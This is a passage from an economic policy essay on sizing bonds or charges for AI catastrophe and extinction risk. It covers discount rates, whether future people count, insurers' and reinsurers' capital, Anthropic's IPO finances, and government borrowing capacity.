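| Years ahead | UK rate before the cut | Freeman and Groom's recommendation | Their recommendation for protection against disasters |
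|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

The old British schedule based its declining discount rates on American interest rates between 1798 and 1999. Freeman and Groom used British consumption since 1830 and found a gentler decline, caused mainly by the possibility that growth will settle at a permanently lower level. Beyond 125 years, they would have officials model the wellbeing of later people directly instead of using a schedule, because small errors in the rate have such large effects.

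The low rates in the last column are for projects such as pandemic preparedness, which pay off when a disaster has left people poor and each pound matters more to them. Safeguards against an AI system that wrecked the economy would qualify for low rates for the same reason. This reasoning fits extinction less well, because there would be no survivors to whom each pound mattered more.

Changing the discount rate does not change the underlying harm. In September 2026 an opposition MP asked how the cut would affect the cost of Britain's treaty with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands, under which Britain makes payments for 99 years. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), the minister replied that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money. If each discount rate is held constant over the full term, the cut raises the payments' present value from about £2.8 billion to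 £3.2 billion.

For a bond against extinction, the American change is much larger. With 2 percent growth, future output has infinite value at the 2023 rate, but $2.4 quadrillion or $12 quadrillion at the restored rates. A developer's charge would therefore depend heavily on which party last rewrote the circular. The British cut makes less difference than it seems to, because Freeman and Groom also lowered expected growth from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The headline rate is 1.5 percentage points above growth both before and after the cut, so if it applies forever, future output is worth $8 quadrillion either way.

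### Extinction inside the discount rate

Economists often justify part of δ by the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy a benefit. Stern gave no other reason for his 0.1 percent. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction amounts to about 9.5 percent over a century. Including this chance makes sense when valuing a sea wall, which is useless if there is nobody left to protect.

A bond is different if its purpose is to price that same chance. Let h be the yearly chance of extinction, and suppose the rest of the discount rate exceeds growth by 1 percentage point. The value of future output is then approximately

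PV = Y ÷ (1% + h)

Suppose a new AI system carries a 1 percent risk of extinction this year and no risk afterwards. If there is no other danger, the future is worth $12 quadrillion and the expected-harm charge is $120 trillion. Now suppose the authority counts the same danger a second time by including that 1 percent in its discount rate. This lowers the value of the future to $6 quadrillion and the charge to $60 trillion.

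The double-counting error grows with the risk. At a 10 percent risk, the correct charge is $1.2 quadrillion, but the double-counted charge is about $109 trillion. The double-counted charge can never exceed $120 trillion, which is one year of output, however dangerous the system is.

A fixed discount rate can also hide the benefit of safety. Suppose a treaty permanently halves a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent. If the authority keeps the risk separate from the discount rate and updates it, the value of future output rises from $10.9 quadrillion to $11.4 quadrillion, a gain of about $520 trillion. If the 0.1 percent is included in an official rate that stays the same, the treaty appears to add no value.

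The old British discount rate included 1 percent for catastrophic risk, which is especially hard to separate into its components. The Treasury's 2003 definition covered events that would wipe out or radically alter a project's returns, from major wars to new technology that made the project obsolete. Freeman and Groom found that three of the four papers behind the figure had estimated an individual's chance of dying. They describe the 1 percent as a mixture of existential risk, personal mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. If all of it were extinction risk, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century.

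Leaving that 1 percent out of the old rate triples the value of future output, from $8 quadrillion to $24 quadrillion. Freeman and Groom keep the 1 percent but use it to account for the tendency of public projects to pay off most when the economy is already doing well. This is a clear improvement for anyone pricing extinction, because the rate no longer includes the risk being priced.

Some extinction risk does belong in the discount rate. If an asteroid might destroy civilisation next century anyway, a developer that destroys it now causes a slightly smaller expected loss. Jones correctly gives AI risk its own term and suggests that the yearly discount factor, 0.99 in the model, could include the other extinction risks.

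The right approach is less clear when the other dangers come from rival developers. Suppose ten developers each create a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction. If the authority treats the other nine as background risk when it charges one of them, it values future output at $6.3 quadrillion instead of $12 quadrillion. Each developer then pays about half as much because its competitors also create risk. The authority can prevent this by including only natural and unrelated dangers in the discount rate, and leaving out all the risks it charges for.

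### What evidence could settle

Better data can narrow the range of estimates for the growth rate. Freeman and Groom lowered their estimate because British consumption has grown more slowly in the past 50 years than in the period used for the old figure. Data can also help estimate η, since people reveal how much an extra dollar matters to them through saving, insurance and support for redistribution. Freeman and Groom put the plausible range of η in Britain at 1 to 1.5.

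Those plausible ranges, growth of 1 to 1.75 percent and a δ of either zero or 0.5 percent, are still too wide for this purpose. Under the simple Ramsey rule, the highest values put all future output at about $8.7 quadrillion. With δ at zero and η at 1, future output has no finite value at any growth rate.

Advanced AI makes past growth a poor guide as well, and faster growth makes the lost future appear less valuable under the output formula. With δ at 0.5 percent and η at 1.25, future output is worth $12 quadrillion if growth is 2 percent but only $4 quadrillion if it is 10 percent. This happens because the formula values everything later people consume at what one more dollar would be worth to them, which is very little if they are rich. Extinction would take away all of their consumption, including food and shelter, so the formula understates the loss whenever η is above 1. Freeman and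 Groom advise against using standard rates for projects big enough to change the economy's growth, and the same advice should apply to a bond.

Data cannot show whether wellbeing matters less because it comes later. Bond prices reflect how living people trade their own money over a few decades, and later generations take no part in those trades. Experts disagree about δ. CETEx urged zero in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, while Freeman and Groom kept 0.5 percent and acknowledged that good evidence was scarce. They would have officials publish the undiscounted effects on each generation so that people can argue about fairness openly.

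An authority setting a bond could publish the same figures, but it would still have to choose one amount. If it counts only people now alive and their deaths would be immediate, it needs no discount rate. To charge for the loss of later centuries, it must choose δ on moral grounds and decide whether people who do not yet exist count at all.

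## Whether people not yet born belong in the sum

Human extinction would kill 8.2 billion people and prevent the birth of everyone who would have come after them. An authority that wants to charge for those future lives must first decide whether it is a loss when someone never exists. If it is, the authority must also estimate how many people would have been born.

### Whether a missing life is a loss

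Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99 percent to everyone was far worse than the step from peace to 99 percent, because it would end a human history that might have lasted billions of years. A sum that covers only living people reverses that ranking. At $10 million per life, the first 99 percent of deaths cost about $81.2 quadrillion and the last 1 percent cost about $820 trillion.

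The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, sides with Parfit. He sees no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor, and thinks that lives have value largely because they belong to a continuing human history. But he concedes that it is hard to say who is harmed by the missing lives. It could be the people who never exist, or the living, who lose their descendants.

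Philosophers who think that only existing people can be harmed deny that the missing lives are a harm at all. A couple who decide against having a child have not injured the child, because there is no child. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that, on this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad only for what it does to past and present lives, and its main effect is to take about 40 years from each person now alive. That would make it a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease.

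British radiation guidelines require at least as much protection for people in the future as for people today, which Kent takes as some support for counting people not yet born. The guidelines are weaker evidence than he suggests, because they protect people who will live near buried waste, and someone can want those people kept safe without thinking it would be a loss if nobody were born there.

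But the person-affecting view has its own difficulty with the waste. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations it leads to a different set of people. As Bostrom notes, the policy would then typically have made no future person better or worse off. A strict supporter of the view would have to say that a leak in 200 years wronged nobody, provided its victims still had lives worth living, which few people would accept.

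Counting only existing people also changes how much danger a new technology could justify. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could raise this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. Launching it would then increase the life expectancy of living people if the chance of immediate extinction were below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. But someone who also counts potential people would reject a launch at either level of risk if waiting could make it safer. Bostrom (2003) calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

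### Counting future people for less

Critical-level utilitarianism is an intermediate view. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define the value of a population as

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + (w₃ − c) + ...

where each w is one person's lifetime wellbeing and c is a fixed critical level. Creating a person improves the world only if that person's wellbeing is above c. People already alive still count in full, because they exist whether they die early or not, so c cancels out of the comparison.

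If a future life is worth $10 million and the critical level is equivalent to $9 million, each missing life adds $1 million to the harm. This view is appealing because a huge population whose lives are barely worth living no longer outweighs a smaller, happier one. Its drawback is that creating someone whose life is good but below the critical level makes the world worse.

Judging a world by its average wellbeing also seems to stop large numbers from dominating. Tarsney and Thomas test this with 10 billion living people, each with a wellbeing of 1, and 100 quadrillion future people, each with a wellbeing of 2. Preventing extinction raises the average from 1 to almost 2. Increasing the wellbeing of everyone now alive by 50% instead raises it to 1.5. Preventing extinction is therefore only about twice as good, however many future people there are.

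The result changes when the average includes other creatures. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that past mammals amount to more than 10 trillion, even after they reduce each animal's weight for its short life and small brain. If 10 trillion such creatures have an average wellbeing of zero, the overall average starts at about 0.001. Preventing extinction still raises it to almost 2, but improving the lives of everyone now alive adds only 0.0005, so preventing extinction is about 4,000 times as good. If the universe also contains a thousand civilisations as large as humanity might become, the ratio is about 40 million, almost the same as when one adds up everyone's wellbeing instead of averaging it.

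Someone could avoid this by leaving out creatures that nobody can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of making the whole world better, and that even then the count might include 10 trillion wild mammals in the next century. Their argument shows that averaging is an unreliable way to keep the total small, but it doesn't give an authority a usable price, because the answer depends on how happy mice and aliens are. If they live better than future humans would, more humans would lower the average, and preventing extinction would make the world worse by that measure.

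### How many people there would be

Kent assumes that 10 billion people are alive at any time, that each lives for 100 years, and that humanity lasts for the billion years of life the Earth has left. That gives 10^17 lives, or 100 quadrillion.

Kent uses this number to set a limit on risk. British policy did not accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people with radiation. Killing everyone alive in 2003 would have been about a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit is 10^-15 a year. Counting future lives makes extinction another 10 million times worse, so he concludes that the yearly risk must be far below 10^-22.

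Kent was responding to physicists who had called a collider safe because its chance of destroying the Earth was below 1 in 50 million. At 1 in 50 million, the expected loss would be 120 lives among the six billion people then alive, or two billion lives if future people are included.

Johnson counts years of life instead of lives. He values each year at $129,000, a figure from research on kidney dialysis, and multiplies it by six billion people and by the five billion years until the expanding Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. The total is $3.87 septillion ($3.87 × 10^24). He doubts the result because it assumes that future people will be glad to be alive, and many might be miserable.

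Bostrom's estimates are higher because he includes people who might live around other stars. He supposes that each of the 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support 10 billion people, or 10^23 people in total at any one time. If computers could run human minds, the supercluster could support about 10^38 lives per century.

The table values each life at $10 million, except in Johnson's row, and discounts nothing.

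| Who counts | Total harm | Multiple of the reference sum | Expected-harm bond for a one-in-a-billion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | $82 quadrillion | 1 | $82 million |
| 10 billion people for a billion years (Kent) | $10^24 | 12 million | $1 quadrillion |
| 6 billion people for 5 billion years (Johnson) | $3.87 × 10^24 | 47 million | $3.9 quadrillion |
| One generation across the supercluster (Bostrom) | $10^30 | 12 trillion | $10^21 |
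| One century of digital minds (Bostrom) | $10^45 | 1.2 × 10^28 | $10^36 |

Using Kent's total raises the bond from $82 million to about eight years of world output. Subtracting a critical level from the value of each future life does little to solve this. If each missing life still counted for $1 million after the subtraction, the bond would be $100 trillion. Kent's total would fall to the reference sum only if the value of each future life exceeded the critical level by just 82 cents.

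Kent's limit is also much stricter than an expected-harm bond based on his own total. A 10^-22 yearly chance of losing 10^17 lives has an expected harm of $100 a year. A developer could pay for a bond covering a far larger risk, but Kent's limit would forbid the work because he sets the limit without weighing the work's benefits.

### Whether humanity would last that long

The totals for a billion years on Earth assume that nothing else would have ended humanity first. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that humanity is very unlikely to survive that long unless extinction risk falls extraordinarily low. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century. Many writers who stress the value of the long-term future put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent.

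If the risk is a constant r per century and each century would bring 10 billion new lives, the expected number of future lives is approximately

10 billion × (1 − r) ÷ r

The formula gives the following totals. The bond in the last column covers both present and future people.

| Extinction risk per century from other causes | Expected future lives | Bond for a one-in-a-billion risk |
|---|---|---|
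| 20% | 40 billion | $482 million |
| 1% | 990 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | $100 billion |
| 1 in a million | 10 quadrillion | $100 trillion |

At a background risk of 20 percent, counting future people makes the bond about six times larger rather than 12 million times larger. Thorstad adds that the population might fall well below a billion, which would shrink the part of each bond that covers future people by another factor of ten or more.

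His correction is convincing if the risk stays high. Some philosophers think instead that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, after which the risk will drop permanently. Even a 1 percent chance that the background risk soon falls to one in a million per century adds 100 trillion expected lives and raises the bond to about $1 trillion. An authority could therefore use the lower figures only if it were nearly certain that the risk will stay high. When it estimates the background risk, as with the discount rate, it should leave out any risk from developers it already charges.

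### What living citizens would pay

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can avoid most of this dispute by basing policy on what present citizens are willing to pay. They show that this already justifies far more spending on safety.

Shulman and Thornley consider a set of American programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost up to $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the programmes cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which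 $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With the assumptions they think more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would reject it. Their approach would count future people only through what citizens would pay on their behalf. If each American paid $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which they think could build extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again.

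The amount included for people not yet born could grow if people thought more about the question. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50 percent among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77 percent among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

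The main objection is that this leaves out most of the harm. Suppose the refuges lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. Paying $1.65 billion for that reduction implies that all future generations are worth $16.5 trillion, about one 60-billionth of Kent's total. If missing lives are a loss to the people who would have lived them, the generosity of people alive today is a poor measure of that loss.

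Shulman and Thornley reply that their policy would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much, because the cheapest measures remove most of the risk. If two measures each halve a 1 percent risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point. This is a strong argument about public spending, since most measures that protect the living also protect their descendants.

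The case for counting only present lives is weaker for a bond when a safety measure protects future people far more than present ones, as in Parfit's comparison. Suppose a developer can change a system so that its worst failure, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, kills 99 percent of people instead of everyone. If only present lives count, the change saves the developer $820 million on an $82 billion bond. If future lives also count and the background risk is 1 percent per century, it saves about $9.9 trillion more. The argument about voters also has less force here, because the developer pays the bond.

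### What future people change about a bond

Counting future people makes a full-value bond larger but doesn't change whether anyone could post it, because nobody could post one even for the people now alive.

With an expected-harm bond, though, counting future people lowers the largest extinction risk a developer can afford to take. A developer with $1 trillion could cover a risk of 1 in 82,000 if only present people count. If future people also count and the background risk is 1 percent per century, it could cover a risk of 1 in 10 million. Using Kent's total, it could cover only 1 in 1 trillion.

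Counting future people also makes some bans easier to defend. Banning a $10 trillion AI system because it has a one-in-a-billion risk of causing extinction implies that each life is worth at least $1.2 trillion if only people now alive count, but only $100,000 if Kent's 10^17 future lives are included.

Counting future people has a less clear effect on the medical research that would save 10,000 lives at a one-in-a-billion risk of killing everyone. At a 1 percent background risk, the research's $100 billion benefit still exceeds its $10 billion bond. With Kent's total, the bond is $1 quadrillion and the research looks indefensible. But Kent accepts that a discovery might also save many future lives. If the research lowered the chance of extinction from pandemics by two in a billion, its benefit under the same method would be $2 quadrillion, and it should go ahead. The decision would then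 depend on which of two tiny probabilities was larger, and the 10,000 patients would hardly affect it.

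## How much insurers, companies and governments could pay

Counting future people raises the estimate of harm but not the amount of money available to pay for it. That money has to come from AI developers, their insurers or governments. Together they have trillions of dollars, but most of it already has another use or would lose its value in the disaster it was meant to cover.

### What insurers hold

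An insurer's surplus is the money it would have left after paying every claim it expects, and it draws on this money when claims exceed what it expected. US property and casualty insurers, which cover buildings, vehicles and legal liability, had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion at the end of 2024.

These insurers pass some of their risk on to reinsurers. *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026), a report from the large insurance broker Aon, estimates that reinsurers worldwide had $790 billion of capital at the end of March 2026. About $649 billion was their own, and $141 billion came from outside investors. Reinsurance News reported a total of $800 billion by the end of June. Gallagher Re, another broker, counts only capital dedicated to reinsurance and put it at $648 billion for the end of 2025, according to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher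 Re Reports* (2026).

The American surplus and the reinsurers' capital overlap because some companies do both kinds of business. Even without the overlap, the total would be about $1.9 trillion, which equals 190,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. The reference sum of $82 quadrillion is about 43,000 times as large.

Catastrophe bonds are part of the outside investors' share. Aon puts the amount outstanding at more than $65 billion. The average new bond in the first half of 2026 was $285 million, and only nine issuers raised more than $500 million each. The $2 billion of catastrophe cover that Trout would require of each frontier developer is about seven times the average bond. Investors have recently accepted wildfire and terrorism risks, but most of their risk still comes from North American hurricanes.

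A single customer can get only a small part of this money. Weil estimates that the largest policies are around $10 billion. An analyst at S&P Global expects the industry to have trouble fully insuring the biggest new data centres, which are worth $20 billion to $30 billion each. Trout and colleagues report that specialised policies for failures of AI systems themselves pay at most $50 million, enough to cover five deaths valued at $10 million each.

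### Why the same surplus cannot be counted twice

An insurer's surplus backs all its policies at once. Suppose an insurer has a $10 billion surplus and sells 20 policies that would each pay $2 billion. Each policy has a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year, and the claims are independent. The insurer can pay five claims, and the chance of six or more in one year is about 1 in 29 million. It can therefore almost certainly pay its claims that year, even though it has promised $40 billion, four times its surplus.

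If one event would trigger all 20 policies, each policy still has a 1 percent chance of a claim, but the insurer also has a 1 percent chance of going bankrupt. If it did, its customers would get a quarter of what it owed them.

AI failures could easily lead to many insurance claims at once. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so thousands of customers could make claims over the same defective model. The insurer AIG nearly failed for a similar reason in 2008. It had promised to cover losses on mortgage investments, and when US house prices fell, its customers demanded money at the same time. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion that September, and the government eventually committed about $182 billion to the company.

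Surplus that guarantees a bond for AI can't also support hurricane and earthquake policies if a single disaster might use it up. If reinsurers set aside their whole $800 billion for AI, they would have to stop reinsuring everything else.

Reinsurers' profit is a better guide to how much they could lose without failing. Aon found that they earned an average annualized return on equity of 14.1 percent in early 2026, or about $92 billion a year on $649 billion of equity. A loss of that size would wipe out roughly a year's profit if nothing else went wrong that year. Trout and colleagues put the limit lower for an AI catastrophe, and think that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not overwhelm them. A loss of $20 billion is equivalent to 2,000 deaths if each life is valued at $10 million.

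Insurers' capital can also shrink in a crisis before they pay any claims, because they invest it. Aon's figures show reinsurers' capital falling from $675 billion in 2021 to $575 billion in 2022, when rising interest rates cut the market value of their bonds. An AI catastrophe could similarly reduce insurers' capital by driving down share prices. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since the launch of ChatGPT. Insurers hold more bonds than shares, which would limit the loss, but they would still have less capital to pay large claims.

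### Insurers' retreat from AI

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Airlines and builders whose loans required that cover had to halt flights and construction until governments intervened. Insurers have started to withdraw cover for AI before any comparable disaster.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues list WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance among the insurers that have filed their own exclusions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude damage from AI. It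 argues that insurers have become the main regulators of AI use in the United States and are regulating "by withdrawal".

The approval rate overstates how far insurers have retreated, since an insurer may get permission for an exclusion and not use it. AIG told the Financial Times in 2025 that it had no plans to use the exclusions it had requested, Futurism reported. In March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in older policies that don't mention AI.

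That accidental cover could help victims, but insurers haven't charged for it or planned for the claims. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a $10 million policy that happens to cover AI, and a fault in one widely used model leads them all to claim the full amount. The bill would be $100 billion, slightly more than a year of reinsurers' profits. Exclusions would shift that bill from the insurers to the businesses. They reduce the money available for AI accidents, but make insurers more likely to be able to pay the claims they still cover.

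### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned of this shortage of insurance in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public. It said a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, or "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", can cover, as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also said its present insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

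Companies put such warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later claim that nobody warned them. A company risks little by saying that insurers "may" lack capacity, and the quoted warning includes no figure for the harm or the capacity. It is much weaker evidence of how much insurers could pay than Aon's accounts of their capital.

At $10 million per life, an incident that killed 80,000 people would do $800 billion of harm, as much as all the reinsurers have. Insurance has also fallen short in a much smaller case. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over copyright, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that its insurance didn't cover the whole amount. Sellers adds that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.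 Paying those indemnities would draw on the same money that a bond would need.

### What an AI company has to lose

The usual measures of a company's wealth can differ widely, as Anthropic's finances show. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the company's market value when it sold shares in November, and *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) gives the amount the sale raised. The cash and computing figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, and the rest come from *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

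| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market value at the share sale | $1.5 trillion |
| Cash before the sale | $131 billion |
| Money raised in the sale | $81.3 billion |
| Commitments to buy computing | about $800 billion |
| Revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss, January to June 2026 | $693 million |
| Net loss, January to June 2026 | $80.7 billion |
| Cash generated by operations, January to June 2026 | $3.9 billion |

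The net loss is the most misleading of these figures because most of it came from a $72.4 billion charge that used no cash. Accounting rules required Anthropic to record the charge because the company's success had raised the value of notes that investors could convert into its shares.

Cash is the best measure of what Anthropic could deposit today. The company had at most about $212 billion after the sale, and probably less, since the prospectus says that existing shareholders would sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. Its computing commitments are almost four times as large. If it put all its cash into a bond, it would need other money to buy the computing that its revenue depends on.

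Revenue matters more for a fee that the company pays every year. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. At that rate, the company would make about $7.4 billion a year in adjusted profit, before the cost of paying employees in shares. If all of that went to an expected-harm charge, it would cover a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 11 million.

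The market value is the largest measure and the hardest to turn into money, and its size is uncertain. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower total than Oreskovic, even though the shares closed that day at $97, well above the sale price of $83. The lower total implies about 13 billion shares and the higher one about 18 billion. The higher count probably includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued.

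### Why shares make poor collateral

Only about a seventh of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion market value is cash. The rest mostly reflects the profits investors expect the company to earn. If one of its models caused a catastrophe, customers might leave, governments might ban the product, and victims would sue. Investors would expect much lower profits, and the shares would lose most of their value just when victims needed the money.

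Suppose an authority wants $500 billion available after a disaster that would cut the developer's share price by 90 percent. The developer would have to pledge shares worth $5 trillion beforehand, more than three times the value of the whole company. If the price fell to zero, no number of shares would be enough.

BP's shares lost more than half their value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon spill. BP still paid about $65 billion over the following years, because it kept selling oil and could sell some of its oil fields. An AI developer that a government had closed down would have no similar income. Its buildings and computers would be worth something, but the price of specialised AI chips would probably fall if other developers had to close too.

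The market value matters for deterrence, even though it can't compensate victims. Owners who would lose $1.5 trillion in a disaster have a strong reason to prevent one, with or without a bond. Pledging the same shares as a bond adds almost no incentive, because the shares would be nearly worthless by the time the owners forfeited them.

Shares work better as a penalty for a violation that leaves the business intact. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion skips a required audit and has to give the government new shares equal to a tenth of the company. The existing owners lose $150 billion, far more than most companies could pay in cash, and the developer can keep operating. But the penalty might have little effect on the people in charge. At Anthropic, a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. If the penalty were paid in ordinary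 shares, the founders would lose money only on the ordinary shares they own, and they would keep control.

### What a government can raise

A government can raise more money than any company. Its capacity depends on its powers to tax, to borrow and, through its central bank, to create money. Little of the money comes from selling what it owns. The US government's accounts for 2024 list about $5.7 trillion of assets, and its liabilities are several times larger. Many of the assets are student loans, buildings and military equipment, which would be hard to sell quickly and harder still in a disaster.

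Taxes are the slowest source of money. The federal government collects about $5.2 trillion a year and already spends more than that. Raising taxes by 5 percent of national output would bring in about $1.6 trillion a year. At that rate, it would take about six years to collect $10 trillion, the value placed on a million deaths.

Borrowing lets a government spend future taxes now. An extra $10 trillion of debt at 4 percent interest would cost $400 billion a year, or nearly 8 percent of U.S. federal revenue, which would be painful but possible. At the same rate, interest on $82 quadrillion would be about $3.3 quadrillion a year, or 26 times the world's annual output.

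A government's borrowing room is the amount it can add to its debt before lenders refuse or demand interest it can't pay. Nobody knows exactly where that limit is until a country reaches it. Ireland reached it after promising in 2008 to cover its banks' debts of about €440 billion, more than twice its yearly output. The promise cost nothing at first, but by late 2010 lenders had lost confidence, and Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue, mostly from other governments and the IMF. A government's promise to cover harm caused by an AI developer could have the same weakness if the possible harm were large compared with the country's economy.

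US federal debt passed $38 trillion in October 2025, somewhat more than a year of national output. Japan's government owes more than twice its annual national output and can still borrow. If American debt could also reach twice national output, the US government could borrow about $27 trillion more. This is a generous guess, since Japan's own central bank and citizens hold much of its debt.

A central bank can create money without limit, but Ireland couldn't do this alone because it uses the euro. New money can stop a panic, in which people hoard cash and sound banks fail, but it can't produce more food or electricity. If there are fewer goods to buy, extra money mostly raises their prices.

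### How much the United States raised for COVID-19

The American response to COVID-19 shows how quickly a rich country can use these powers. In March 2020 Congress approved about $2.2 trillion of relief, 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The Treasury borrowed about $2.75 trillion between April and June. The Federal Reserve increased its assets from about $4.2 trillion in late February to $7.2 trillion in early June.

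Congress passed relief laws in 2020 and 2021 that came to about $5 trillion. That sum overlaps with the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, because the Fed was buying government bonds while the Treasury issued them. The relief also contributed to the inflation that followed, which peaked at 9.1 percent in 2022, although economists disagree about how much of it came from the relief and how much from shortages.

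The government spent five trillion dollars, six times the world's reinsurance capital, but that would have covered only half of the harm from a million deaths. Most of the money went towards replacing lost incomes and supporting struggling businesses and public services. The government offered families up to $9,000 towards each funeral, less than a thousandth of the value of a statistical life.

Raising the money quickly also depended on conditions that a worse catastrophe might remove. In March 2020 investors sold even US government bonds to get cash, and trading broke down until the Federal Reserve bought bonds on a huge scale. After that, lenders still trusted the government, the payment system worked, and most people kept their jobs. World output fell by only 2.7 percent that year. The episode is good evidence that a rich state could raise $5 trillion after another pandemic like COVID-19,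 but much weaker evidence that it could do so after a disaster that destroyed half the economy.

### The highest risk each fund could cover

Under the expected-harm rule, a fund of W dollars can cover a harm of H dollars up to the probability

p* = W ÷ H

For a $10 billion insurance policy and the reference sum, p* is $10 billion ÷ $82 quadrillion, or about 1.2 in ten million. The table also gives p* for larger and smaller funds, and for a million deaths, where H is $10 trillion.

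| Fund | Size | Highest risk of extinction | Highest risk of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI policy | $50 million | 1 in 1.6 billion | 1 in 200,000 |
| Largest ordinary policies | $10 billion | 1 in 8.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| All catastrophe bonds | $65 billion | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 154 |
| Anthropic's cash, at most | $212 billion | 1 in 387,000 | 1 in 47 |
| All reinsurance capital | $800 billion | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 12.5 |
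| A round $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 10 |
| US pandemic relief, 2020–21 | $5 trillion | 1 in 16,400 | 1 in 2 |
| Guess at US borrowing room | $27 trillion | 1 in 3,000 | any risk |
| A year of world output | $126 trillion | 1 in 650 | any risk |

A developer that posed a 1 percent risk of extinction would owe $820 trillion, more than any fund in the table. Adding the funds together wouldn't close the gap and would count some money twice. For example, reinsurers already hold catastrophe bond investors' money, and governments would have to repay their debts out of future output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan. That estimate covers AI as a whole, but if Anthropic's systems alone posed a 10 percent risk, it would be about 39,000 times the risk the company's cash could cover.

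Scaling the value per life to each country's income cuts the total for everyone alive to $13.7 quadrillion, so each fund can cover an extinction risk six times as high. The world's reinsurance capital could then cover a risk of 1 in 17,000, which is still far below 1 percent.

Each fund can also pay its full amount only once. If ten developers with equal risks shared the reinsurers' $800 billion, each could impose an extinction risk of only about 1 in a million. If each developer released a new system every six months and paid again for each one, the limit would be 1 in 2 million per release in the first year, and no money would be left for the second year.

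The expected harm from a disaster that kills a million people is much easier to cover. A $10 billion policy could cover a risk of 1 in 1,000, and Anthropic's cash could cover a risk of about 2 percent. An expected-harm charge is therefore realistic for disasters of this size, provided the developer can reduce the risk to about 1 percent or less.

But a fund large enough to cover the charge may be far too small to compensate victims' families, so an authority that wants compensation as well as deterrence needs a much larger one. If a developer paid $10 billion for a 1 in 1,000 risk and a million people then died, their families would get $10,000 per death. The $1 trillion fund would pay $1 million per death. Only the last two funds in the table could pay $10 million per death, and both are rough measures of what an economy might provide.

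### What money can buy after a catastrophe

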